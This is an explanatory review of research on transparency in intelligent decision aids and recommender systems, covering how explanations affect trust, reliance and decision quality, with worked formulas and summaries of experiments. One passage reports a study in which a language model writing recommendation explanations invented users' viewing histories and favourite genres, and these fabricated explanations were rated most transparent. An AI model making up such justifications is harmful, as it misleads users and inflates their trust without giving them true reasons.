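# Transparency in intelligent decision aids and its effect on the quality of decisions

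## Decision aids, transparency and how a decision is scored

An intelligent decision aid is software that recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. Such aids help doctors narrow down a diagnosis, suggest products to online shoppers, and show airport staff warnings on a luggage scanner's screen. The computations behind the advice are too complex to show in full, so designers have to decide how much users should see. Transparency is the degree to which users understand why an aid gave a recommendation, or how it produces recommendations in general. Designers mostly pursue it through explanations, which accompany a recommendation and give a reason for it. For example, an online shop may note that buyers of one item also bought another.

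Users tend to like explanations, but it is much less clear that explanations help them choose well. Some experiments have found better decisions, some worse and some no difference, and researchers disagree about why. The results seem contradictory partly because the experiments have often measured different things.

### What counts as a decision aid

Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, sets four conditions:

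- The software recommends specific actions or items.
- It arrives at them by artificial intelligence, statistical modelling or similarly complex computation, which nobody could lay out for the user clearly and in its entirety.
- It has an interface through which the user gets the recommendations.
- It does not select or carry out anything without the user's approval.

The definition requires complexity, which excludes a printed checklist, where transparency would be trivial. It also requires approval, which excludes software that acts alone, such as a spam filter that deletes mail without asking. The definition includes a language model that proposes an answer to an exam question and leaves the choice to the user, although Solomon wrote before such models were common.

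DXplain, a clinical aid that dates from the 1980s, meets all four conditions. A clinician enters information about a patient and receives a set of diagnoses that deserve serious consideration. In shopping, Amazon's recommender system, a decision aid that suggests items to suit one person's tastes, picks products from a catalogue far too large to browse. In security, image-recognition software alerts a luggage screener to a possibly hazardous item, and the screener decides whether to open the bag.

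These cases differ in how a decision can be scored. A bag either holds a hazardous item or does not, so an experimenter can mark the screener's decision right or wrong. But only the shopper can judge whether a camera was a good purchase, so researchers who study shopping aids use indirect measures, such as how well the chosen product matches the buyer's stated preferences, or how often buyers switch to another product when offered a free exchange.

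### One recommendation, worked by hand

An aid's inner logic is the data and steps it uses to reach a recommendation. In many recommender systems this is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from other people's ratings. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), the earliest such methods were inspired by word of mouth, in which people ask friends whose taste they trust.

The software stores everyone's ratings and computes, for each pair of users, how similar their past ratings are. To predict how a user will like a film, it finds the most similar users who have rated that film, her "neighbours", and averages their ratings, giving more weight to closer neighbours. Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Trust your neighbors*, give the standard form, where each w is a neighbour's similarity to the user and each r is that neighbour's rating:

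predicted rating = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the result on the rating scale. Suppose three neighbours have similarity weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and rate a film 5, 4 and 1. The weighted ratings are 4.5, 2.4 and 0.3, which add up to 7.2, and the weights add up to 1.8. The prediction is 7.2/1.8 = 4.0, and the system recommends the film.

A user who sees only "4.0" learns nothing about the third neighbour. An explanation that listed the three ratings would reveal the dissenting 1 and show that the other two neighbours alone would have produced 4.6. She might then look up what people dislike about the film. But a bare list could also mislead her, because the dissenter's rating carries only a sixth of the total weight. If she weighted the three ratings equally, she would get an average of 3.3. The formula also ignores differences in how people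 use rating scales, which Nikolakopoulos and colleagues call an important flaw. One person's 4 may be another's 5. Systems usually correct for this before averaging, which adds another step for an explanation to include or leave out.

Predictions from neighbour methods are among the easiest to explain, because designers can show users where a prediction came from. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues count this among the methods' main advantages. Other recommenders learn numerical factors from all the ratings, and those factors need not correspond to anything with a name. Solomon notes that artificial neural networks, which clinical aids have also used, give no clear reasoning for their conclusions. Such systems have no neighbours to list, so the designer has to construct an explanation in another way.

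### Understanding, feeling informed, agreeing and choosing well

If the user does see the three ratings, an experimenter could measure at least four things about her, which writers on transparency often fail to distinguish.

Her real understanding is what she could show in a test, such as by working out how the prediction changes if the dissenter leaves the system. Her perceived transparency is how well she says she understands, typically on a five-point scale. She might give herself the top score while wrongly believing that the ratings came from professional critics. Agreement means following the aid's recommendation, here to watch the film, whether the recommendation is good or bad. Decision quality is how good the choice turns out to be by a standard independent of the aid. That standard is a correct answer where one exists, or in this case whether she is glad afterwards that she watched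 the film.

Understanding an aid, following its advice and making a good decision do not guarantee one another. A user who understands an aid perfectly can reject its advice for that very reason, and a user who follows advice she does not understand can still do well if the aid is good. In one of Solomon's experiments, users who felt they understood the aid agreed with it more, whatever the quality of its advice.

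The choice of measure therefore determines what an experiment can establish, and experiments differ in what they measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen scored the accuracy of final decisions, eight counted how often participants agreed with the aid, and four collected ratings of how well participants understood the advice. Solomon cites a 2012 medical review by Bright and colleagues, who found that only a fifth of the randomised trials of clinical aids had assessed decision outcomes.

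An explanation can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy, so a study that measured only confidence might wrongly count the explanation as a success. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. When they then saw an explanation as well, they became more confident but no more accurate.

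Trust is distinct from reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on the advice or handing over the task. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Someone short of time may also accept advice from a system she distrusts. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. High trust ratings after an explanation are therefore weak evidence of what users will do, and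 even weaker evidence of whether they will be right.

### Scoring a two-option choice

Solomon describes a doctor who asks a computer system for treatment options. If the system proposes the best treatment and the doctor rejects it for a worse one, the system has failed to help. If it proposes a poor treatment and the doctor follows it when they would otherwise have chosen a better one, the system has done harm. Rejecting a correct recommendation is under-reliance, and following an incorrect one is over-reliance. Following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice lead to good decisions.

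Where the choice has only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, the four possibilities yield an exact score. As Schoeffer and colleagues set it out, final accuracy is the share of cases in which the user follows right advice plus the share in which the user overrides wrong advice. Let p be the probability that the aid is right, a the probability that the user follows it when it is right, and b the probability that the user follows it when it is wrong. Then:

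accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

In these terms, b is the rate of over-reliance and 1 − a is the rate of under-reliance. If an aid is right 80% of the time and a user follows 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, she follows right advice in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of all cases and overrides wrong advice in 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, for an accuracy of 0.66. The table shows what happens when an explanation changes her behaviour, first with this aid and then with one that is right only 40% of the time.

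| Change in the user's behaviour | p | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, good aid | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Follows all advice more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Tells right from wrong better | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Starting point, poor aid | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Follows all advice more | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Tells right from wrong better | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |

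An explanation that only persuades raises both a and b. If both rise by d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d, which is a gain if the aid is right more than half the time and a loss if it is right less often. An explanation that improves discrimination raises a and lowers b. If each moves by d, accuracy rises by d, regardless of how often the aid is right.

A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that users have become better judges of the advice. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a polished explanation with no useful content could add six points to accuracy by making people more compliant. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical explanations for an aid that is right 70% of the time. Both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, users follow 30% of recommendations, down from 50%, and never follow wrong advice. With the second, they follow 90%, including all the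 wrong advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues worked back from the published results of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the aid was right in about 67% of cases. Their figures imply that participants who saw static explanations followed the aid about 85% of the time when it was right (a = 0.85) and about 87% of the time when it was wrong (b = 0.87). These participants were right in 61.5% of cases, fewer than the aid would have been alone. Doing better than both the aid alone and the person alone, which researchers call human-AI synergy, is a harder test than improving on a starting point.

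Under this formula, a user can score higher by over-relying on the aid. The user in the first row of the table scores 0.66, but she would have scored 0.80 by following every recommendation, which is total over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining good reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because that definition combines the difficulty of knowing how often the aid is right with the difficulty of recognising when it is better than one's own judgement. They propose to separate the two by comparing each user with an ideal one who follows the aid equally often but always on the best occasions. The gap between their scores is the loss from poor discrimination. The gap between the ideal user's score and the best attainable score is the loss from following the aid too often or too seldom.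 This is a fairer account of the user who follows every recommendation, though it requires the experimenter to know what people would have chosen unaided.

That knowledge also matters because people can agree with an aid without being influenced by it. Someone who ignores the aid and picks the right one of two options 70% of the time, whether or not the aid is right, will match 70% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. She will seem to tell good advice from bad, though she has read none of it. To rule this out, many experimenters ask for an answer first, then show the recommendation and allow a change of mind. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, counts reliance only where the first answer differed from the aid's. Raees and Papangelis found a design of this kind in 20 of their 22 studies. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to present the task and advice together, because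 people may stick to a first answer and because in much real work they never give one before seeing the advice.

Finally, the term (1 − p)(1 − b) holds only if there are two options, so that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right one. With more than two options, a user can spot a bad recommendation and still choose badly. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers to questions on which confidence was low. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Of those who rejected a wrong suggestion, only 28.9% gave the correct answer.

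## Why users prefer recommenders that explain themselves

Much of the evidence that people like explanations comes from recommender systems. Some of the earliest comes from MovieLens, a website that uses collaborative filtering to predict how its members will rate films. *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reports two experiments with MovieLens users. The first compared explanations by how much each made people want to see a film. The second examined whether explanations helped people choose films in everyday life.

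### The MovieLens experiments

In the first experiment, 78 users considered a film recommendation with 21 different explanations and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each one would make them to go and see the film. Versions with no extra data averaged about 4.5, which is the baseline for the rest.

A bar chart of the ratings that the user's neighbours had given the film scored highest, at 5.25. It grouped the good ratings (4 and 5) and the bad ones (1 and 2), so a user could quickly see which group was larger. A simple statement that MovieLens had been right 80% of the time came second, at 5.19. Explanations that mentioned similar films the user had rated, or a favourite actor or actress, also scored well. But some explanations scored below the baseline. Those that relied on correlations, for example, were hard to understand and made people less willing to see the film.

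These scores measure persuasion. The 80% figure was invented, yet it scored within 0.06 points of the best chart. Herlocker and colleagues had also picked a recommendation that the data supported well, so no participant had a bad one to reject. The experiment therefore could not test their argument that explanations would help users notice a system's errors.

In the second experiment, 210 users filed 743 reports on films they had seen. Of these users, 97 answered an exit survey, and 86% of those wanted MovieLens to keep the explanations. Because fewer than half answered, the survey may overrepresent people who liked the explanations. Even so, it is a clear sign of approval from people who were choosing real films. However, the groups did not differ significantly in their share of correct decisions.

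Herlocker and colleagues wrote that this second result neither proved nor disproved that explanations improve people's choices, because many uncontrolled factors could have affected it, and they asked for better controlled studies. Participants chose their own films in their own time and reported on them afterwards, so differences in the quality of the films showing at the time could easily hide a modest effect.

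The reports also covered only films that people went to see, so they missed decisions to skip a film. Some of these would have been good decisions, as when an explanation put someone off a film she would have hated, and others bad, as when someone skipped a film he would have loved. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations make no difference, and no evidence that they do harm. It does show that people can want explanations even when these don't measurably improve their choices.

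### Liking, trust and acceptance

Later researchers often describe explanations as building "trust", but they have measured several different things under that name.

Sinha and Swearingen (2002), in *The Role of Transparency in Recommender Systems*, studied people using five music recommenders. Participants liked recommendations more, and were more confident in them, when they felt they understood why the system had made them. Sinha and Swearingen called these results preliminary. Their comparison of recommendations that seemed transparent with ones that did not also does not establish that transparency made people like them more. Someone who loves a band may find a recommendation of a similar band both pleasing and easy to understand, even if the system doesn't explain it.

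*Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), a study of film explanations, cites Sinha and Swearingen as having demonstrated that transparency increases both trust and satisfaction. Sinha and Swearingen measured how much users liked songs and how confident they felt about them. These measures can fairly be read as satisfaction, but they do not establish that users trusted the system that suggested the songs.

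Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust*, compared three versions of an art recommender for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam that differed in how they explained their recommendations. The recommender suggests artworks that share properties, such as an artist or a theme, with works the user has rated highly. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group could click a "why?" link that listed the shared properties. A third saw a confidence rating, as a percentage, that the user would be interested. All participants then picked six artworks, recommended or not, for a short talk about their own taste.

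The "why?" link made people pick more of the recommended works, but the experiment did not detect any other change in their attitude toward the system. The table compares the group that had the link with the group that saw only recommendations. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction, if the link had no effect.

| Measure | No explanation (22 people) | "Why?" link (19 people) | Probability by chance |
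|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six chosen, median | 1 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Trust in the system, median on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.224 |
| Perceived competence, median on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.310 |
| Intention to use it again, median on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.352 |
| Would let the system choose for them | 11 people | 10 people | Not significant |

The percentages shown to the third group affected none of these measures. When Cramer and colleagues sent a follow-up questionnaire eight weeks later, 53 of the 60 participants replied, and their opinions had hardly changed.

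This experiment does not establish that explanations fail to increase trust, although writers often cite it for that claim. All four medians are higher for the group with the link, and with about 20 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in trust. It may also have exaggerated the effect on what people picked. Cramer and colleagues left 22 of their 82 participants out of the analysis, including anyone in the "why?" group who had not used the link. Everyone who remained in that group had therefore shown some interest in explanations, but the comparison group was not selected in this way.

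The experiment also helps answer the question that Sinha and Swearingen left open. Across all 60 participants, those who felt they understood the system better were more inclined to use it again (correlation 0.52). But explanations made people feel they understood the system better without detectably increasing their intention to use it. So at least part of the correlation may arise because liking a system makes people feel that they understand it.

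In interviews with 21 participants, those who had the "why?" link also understood the system better, describing its workings more accurately. But how well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they actually understood it (a correlation of 0.005). Asking users whether an explanation helped them understand therefore measures something close to satisfaction.

Cramer and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more recommendations without trusting the system more because the explanations showed its limits as well as its reasons. Participants often loved an artwork for its colours, its sense of movement or a link to their family history, but the system had only the categories that museum experts had assigned. Some participants did not understand why "militia paintings" should interest them, while an art expert found the term too simple.

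Consistent with this account, a companion paper by Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008), *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, found that users' opinions of the system's competence were related to its actual competence only when they could see explanations. If explanations raise the opinions of users the system serves well and lower those of users it serves badly, the average opinion may not change.

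*Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (Pu and Chen, 2006) did report gains in trust, but from a different comparison. Each of the 72 participants chose a digital camera with one interface and a notebook computer with the other. One interface was a ranked list in which a "why" note compared each product with the most popular one. The other showed the most popular product at the top and grouped the rest by their trade-offs, under headings such as one for notebooks that were cheaper and had faster processors but weighed more.

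On five-point scales, participants rated the grouped display higher for competence (3.31 against 2.75) and were more willing to use it again (3.27 against 2.67). They also felt that it took less effort (2.54 against 3.10), although both interfaces took about 2.6 minutes on average.

Both interfaces explained their recommendations, so this experiment shows only that people preferred one way of explaining to another, not that explanations build trust. They may have preferred the grouping simply because it made the products easier to browse. The competence score came from two statements, one about feeling comfortable with the interface and one about comparing products efficiently, and both are closer to ease of use than to trust. In an earlier survey of 53 users, Pu and Chen found that people who thought a recommender was competent were more inclined to return to it, but not necessarily to buy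 from the same website. Many planned to compare prices elsewhere first.

### Explanations written by language models

These early systems filled in fixed charts and templates. Newer recommenders can use a language model to write a fluent explanation for each user, and users mostly like these explanations. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, by Lubos and colleagues (2024), 97 users gave model-written explanations higher scores for trust and satisfaction than explanations from templates.

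*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative experiment because it included a group that saw no explanation. The researchers collected film ratings from students and staff at a Belgian university, and 326 people then each judged three recommendations made for them. The recommender describes each user as a mixture of five typical viewers, such as one who likes dark psychological films. A language model wrote the explanations from this mixture, from films the user had liked, or from both.

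Participants received all three kinds of explanation well, with a median score of 4 out of 5 on every question. But they did not like the recommended films any more than the group without explanations did. A difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 64% of the time. Participants also tended to agree that the explanation made them more likely to watch the film. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that explanations may make people more willing to follow a recommendation even when they do not change how much people like the film. However, the group without explanations did not answer that question, so there is no baseline for comparison.

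Participants found explanations based on films they had liked slightly more transparent than those based on the mixture of viewers, even though the recommender did not work by comparing new films with old favourites. The explanations they found clearer were justifications, whose reasons need not be the ones the system used to reach its recommendation. Some participants complained that the explanations based on the mixture were vague and could have applied to any film. Those explanations also revealed little about the underlying calculation, because the researchers had told the language model not to mention it.

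Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. They asked 216 people to rate explanations for film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and satisfaction. A language model had written the explanations from different amounts of information. In one condition, it was given no information about the user's history or how the recommender worked, only instructions to write for a layperson and make the system more transparent. When the model lacked information about the user's preferences, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

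These explanations, which could not have been factually correct, received the highest average rating, 3.63. Explanations based only on the recommender's actual path to the film received the lowest, 3.12. Length may account for much of the gap. The lowest-rated explanations averaged one sentence of about 28 words, and across the whole experiment people gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. The recommendations also came from an existing dataset of other people's preferences, so participants could not check claims about viewing history from memory. People might be less satisfied with explanations that misstate their own tastes. Still, the ratings show that people can find an explanation transparent when it reveals nothing about the system.

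Outside film recommendation, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested a decision aid for optimisation tasks, in which the software suggests settings to try next. Participants trusted the aid more with an explanation than in a baseline phase without one, whether the explanation took the form of rules, pictures or ordinary language. Practice with the aid may explain part of the increase in trust. This result may differ from the Rijksmuseum one because of the task, the size of the study or the questionnaire, but nobody has compared these directly. According to Manderlier and colleagues, a 2024 review of 97 user studies by Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally improved how well people felt they understood a system but had inconsistent effects on trust.

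### Where the preference might come from

One proposed reason is uncertainty. People have to choose a film before they know whether they will enjoy it, and an explanation helps them judge. If this is right, explanations should matter more when a bad choice has worse consequences or when people cannot inspect the item first. The users Pu and Chen surveyed said roughly this, wanting a short sentence for films and books but more detail for cars and houses. The same reasoning would help explain the Rijksmuseum result, since participants could see a picture of each artwork at once and lost nothing if they disliked it. Cramer and colleagues suggest that trust may matter less in such a setting.

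The percentages in the same experiment gave users direct information about uncertainty, yet users rated them as slightly less than useful. The figures stayed below 50% for most of a session, which made one participant feel that the system was not sure of anything. Another liked an artwork that the system rated 8% certain and disliked one rated 27%. Perhaps people want to feel less uncertain and do not much care to learn how uncertain they should be. But the form of the information could matter too. Cramer and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by McNee and colleagues in which simple marks for riskier film recommendations made users more satisfied overall, although experienced users became less satisfied after receiving instruction about the marks.

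Users may also prefer explanations because they give a sense of control. A user who knows why a system suggests something can try to change what it suggests next. When some of the Rijksmuseum participants saw that a high rating for one Asian artwork would bring more of the same, they rated Asian art lower than they otherwise would have, to keep their recommendations varied. In the interviews reported in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users said that explanations would help them decide which posts to engage with and which to ignore. They also wanted the posts they ignored to stop appearing. Most had never used a system that gave such explanations, so they were predicting their own behaviour. Some expected that other users would find explanations boring or unnecessary.

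If control is what people value, an explanation alone should not satisfy them for long. Cramer and colleagues warn that people will become frustrated if they can see that a system's criteria are wrong but cannot correct them. A fairly direct test would be to compare explanations with and without a way to make corrections, but none of the experiments on trust and liking described so far did this.

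The remaining proposal is that explanations give people reasons to feel confident in the recommendation and in whoever made it. Wang and Benbasat (2007), whose work Cramer and colleagues summarise, tested explanations in a system that advised people on digital cameras. When the system explained why it asked its questions and how its advice served the customer, people believed more strongly that it was acting in their interests. When it explained how it had reached its advice, they also thought it more competent.

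What an explanation reveals can also lower users' opinion of a recommender. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* describes a 2023 experiment by Sun and colleagues with 341 users of a system that recommended fitness plans. People trusted its recommendations less when an explanation revealed that it used their friends' activity on social media, partly because of privacy concerns.

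An explanation may not need much content to persuade users. Manderlier and colleagues point to the "because effect", which Langer and colleagues described in 1978. People are more likely to agree to a request when it comes with a reason, even a trivial one. The invented 80% in the first MovieLens experiment and the invented viewing histories that Wardatzky and colleagues tested both fit this pattern. But the MovieLens explanations that scored below the baseline also gave reasons, so people seem to need a reason they can follow, whether or not it is a good one.

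These causes could all operate at once, and the experiments do not separate them well. However, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) notes evidence that some users feel a system is transparent and trust it without opening its explanations, as long as they know the explanations are there. An unread explanation cannot make a user less uncertain about a particular film, but it may reassure her that she could check the system's reasons if she wanted to, or that its designers had nothing to hide.

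## Whether explained recommendations lead to better choices

Most recommenders suggest films, books and music, where tastes differ, so one person can love a film that another hates without either being wrong. Researchers therefore have to judge a choice by what the person thinks of the item after trying it. Asking people whether an explanation helped them decide is not enough, because they usually answer before they have tried the item.

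### Rating an item twice

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, built a measure on this idea that later researchers have reused. A person reads an explanation and rates how much she expects to like the item. She then tries the item and rates it again:

gap = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

A gap of zero means the explanation gave her an accurate idea of her later opinion. A positive gap means she overestimated it, and a negative gap means she underestimated it.

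Suppose a user reads in a recommender's explanation that a film stars her favourite actor, and before watching she rates it 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. The actor has only one short scene, and after watching she rates the film 3. The gap between her ratings is 6 − 3 = +3, and she has wasted an evening. Another user reads that a film is a documentary, a genre he says he dislikes, and rates it 2. The experimenter asks him to watch it anyway, and he then rates it 5, so the gap is 2 − 5 = −3. Outside an experiment, he would have skipped the film and not found out that he would have liked it.

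These two gaps average zero, although the explanations misled both people badly. Researchers can keep the gaps from canceling out by averaging their absolute values, which gives 3 here. Bilgic and Mooney also checked the correlation between first and second ratings, which is high only if people end up preferring the items they expected to prefer.

An average of signed gaps can hide large errors, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) used such averages to compare several kinds of explanation, with 147 questionnaire responses and a scale of 1 to 5. The averages ran from −0.18 to 0.30. Explanations based on an item's content averaged −0.02, so they did not systematically oversell or undersell, but large errors in both directions could also have produced that average.

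Gaps of the same size may also differ in how much harm they do. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) report from their earlier work that users found overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and minded overestimates more for expensive purchases. Users also objected more to a two-point error at the bottom of the scale than to one at the top. That last preference has little to do with decision quality, since someone whose rating moves from 1 to 3 out of 5 would probably have skipped the item either way.

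### Promoting an item and helping people judge it

Bilgic and Mooney wanted to separate two things an explanation can do. It can promote an item, which means persuading people to take it, or it can help them predict how much they will like it. They called the latter "satisfaction", though most later studies use that word for how much people like the explanation itself. They compared three styles of explanation in a book recommender:

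- A neighbour explanation was a chart of the ratings that similar readers had given the book.
- A keyword explanation listed words from the book's description that matched the user's tastes.
- An influence explanation listed the books whose ratings by the user had contributed most to the recommendation.

Participants rated each book from its explanation, read about it online as a substitute for reading the book, and then rated it again. With the neighbour chart, they overestimated how much they would like the books. With the keyword and influence explanations, their first ratings predicted their later ones more accurately.

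A likely reason is that the system recommends a book because similar readers liked it, so a chart of their ratings will nearly always look good. The chart shows that the book is popular with people like the user, but little about whether she might be an exception. This kind of chart misled people about books here, and it was also the most persuasive explanation for films in the first MovieLens experiment.

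Tintarev and Masthoff expected a similar result for digital cameras but did not find one. They showed some participants a chart of customer reviews, in which 326 of 370 were good. On average, these participants underestimated the cameras by 0.77 points out of 7. Several distrusted charts with few reviews or no criticism, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good". However, this chart covered all reviewers, while the book chart covered only readers similar to the user. Participants also gave their second rating after reading the camera's mostly favourable reviews, which would tend to turn an overestimate into an underestimate. The experiment shows that people can discount a chart that looks too positive, but it is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

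Music offers a more direct test, because people can try a song in minutes. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), people rated how likely they were to try an artist after seeing an explanation based on other people's tastes, and later rated the artist after listening. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.17, so the first accounted for about 3% of the variation in the second. People were most likely to say they would try an artist when the explanation named a close friend who liked the artist and gave the number of friends who did. But artists shown with their overall popularity received the highest average rating after listening, 4.86 against 4.63.

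That difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, so it does not show that overall popularity is a better guide. The low correlation is more informative, although the first question was about willingness to listen and the second was about enjoyment. A person can be unlikely to seek out an artist and still expect to enjoy the music.

### Personalised explanations for films and cameras

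An explanation tailored to the user ought to do better than a popularity chart if the chart's problem is that it ignores individual taste. Tintarev and Masthoff tested this in four experiments. One group saw personalised explanations describing the features each user had called important, such as a favourite actor or a camera's zoom. A second group saw explanations describing features that were not tailored to them. A third saw a baseline explanation with no features, such as that the film was among the top 100 on a film website.

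The researchers picked the items at random, so participants had to judge poor matches as well as good ones. Some explanations told the user that a film belonged to a genre she did not want to see. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews between the two ratings. In the fourth, they watched up to three short films, each 3 to 30 minutes long.

The table compares the two kinds of explanation that described features. Satisfaction is how participants rated the explanation, from 1 to 7, before they tried the item. The gap is the average absolute change in their rating of the item, so smaller is better.

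| Experiment | People in all groups | Satisfaction, personalised | Satisfaction, not personalised | Gap, personalised | Gap, not personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first experiment | 46 | 3.09 | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Films, second experiment | 33 | 3.31 | 2.72 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Cameras | 47 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 1.88 | 1.14 |
| Short films, watched | 48 | 3.21 | 3.51 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

In the first three experiments, people preferred the personalised explanations but judged the items less accurately with them. The result was clearest for cameras, where both differences were statistically significant. People liked the explanations that described the features they had chosen, but those who read only the camera's type, brand and price made initial judgments closer to their later opinions.

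Tintarev and Masthoff's evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that personalisation was in most cases clearly detrimental to good decisions. Personalisation significantly widened the gap only for cameras, and it slightly narrowed the gap in the one experiment where people watched the films. The results do count against the expectation that personalisation would help, since it did not significantly reduce the gap in any of the four experiments. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) describes similarly weak results elsewhere, including a study by Gedikli and colleagues in which personalisation had only a modest effect on satisfaction and on the accuracy of users' judgements.

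Every group in the four experiments received some kind of explanation, so there was no comparison with people who saw none. The short-film experiment came closest to testing whether explanations help at all, because participants first rated each film from its title alone. They declined to give a rating 35.6% of the time when they had only the title, and 15.9% of the time once they had an explanation. So even a simple explanation helped people form an opinion. But Tintarev and Masthoff do not report whether these opinions were closer to the final ratings than those formed from titles.

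### People who decline to answer, and people who answer in the middle

Willingness to give a rating is a result in itself, but it also complicates the measure. Someone who says she has no opinion has no first rating, so the average excludes her. An explanation that leaves many people unable to judge can therefore still score well, because the score reflects only the few who gave a rating.

With cameras, 16.7% of first ratings were missing in the group that saw the standard features, compared with 1.6% in the group that saw personalised ones. The missing ratings could have made the standard features look better than they were, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. For the two groups to come out equal, the missing ratings would have needed an average gap of about 5.6 points out of a possible 6. A more natural reading is that personalised explanations made people more willing to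 give an opinion without making it more accurate.

Ratings in the middle of the scale create a different distortion. A person who starts at 4 out of 7 can be wrong by at most 3 points, whereas one who starts at 7 can be wrong by 6. In the short-film experiment, the baseline explanation had the smallest gap, 1.09, but 28.9% of its first ratings were missing and most of the rest were close to 4. Tintarev and Masthoff suspect that its good score came from people who chose the middle because they did not know what to think.

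A participant who ignored every explanation and always answered 4 would have had an average gap of roughly 1.6 points. This estimate assumes that later ratings follow a bell curve with the averages and spread that Tintarev and Masthoff report. In the short-film experiment, both kinds of feature explanation did slightly worse than that, as did personalised explanations for cameras. The explanations without personalisation did clearly better in the first three experiments, with gaps between 0.96 and 1.14. Participants in those experiments read reviews instead of trying the items, so the best results may partly reflect how well people can predict the effect of reading reviews.

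Personalised information may mislead people because they do not know which features predict their own enjoyment. A favourite actor can give a poor performance or have a minor role, and Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that mentioning him raises expectations that the film then fails to meet. In the short-film experiment, many of the named actors had only voiced animated characters, and participants often did not recognise them. One participant pointed out that a star's name is little help to someone who does not know the star. This may be why participants in that experiment no longer preferred the personalised explanations.

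### Measures from online shopping

Researchers who study shopping aids have scored decisions in other ways. Xiao and Benbasat, who reviewed this field in 2007, define a recommendation agent as software that elicits a consumer's preferences and bases its recommendations on them. An experimenter can then score a shopper's purchase against the preferences she stated.

For example, a shopper might say that price counts for 50% of her decision, zoom for 30% and weight for 20%. If one camera scores 8, 4 and 6 out of 10 on these features, its match is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4. Another that scores 5, 9 and 7 has a match of 6.6, so it would be the slightly better choice. With this method, she doesn't have to buy and use both cameras. But it assumes that choosing by her stated preferences will make her happy, and the camera experiment above gives some reason to doubt that. If an aid ranks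 products by the same weights, anyone who follows it will automatically score well.

Aksoy, Cooil and Lurie (2011) divide measures of decision quality into those that depend on a person's preferences, those that do not, and subjective ones. One measure that does not depend on preferences is whether the shopper bought a product when another in the shop was better in some respect and worse in none. Subjective measures include the shopper's confidence in the choice. Aksoy and colleagues warn that the kind of aid researchers study tends to determine the measure they use, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

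Another way to measure decision quality is to let shoppers choose a product, show them the full range, and then let them switch for free. A lower rate of switching counts as better decisions. Tintarev and Masthoff trace this measure to Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*. But it ignores how bad the first choice was. If an explanation moves people from a terrible camera to a good one, but a third camera is better still, they will switch with or without the explanation, and it will seem to have had no effect.

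Häubl and Trifts used a simulated online store to test a recommendation agent and a table in which shoppers could compare and sort products. Shoppers who used the table seriously considered fewer but better products. The table also improved some, but not all, indicators of the quality of their final decisions.

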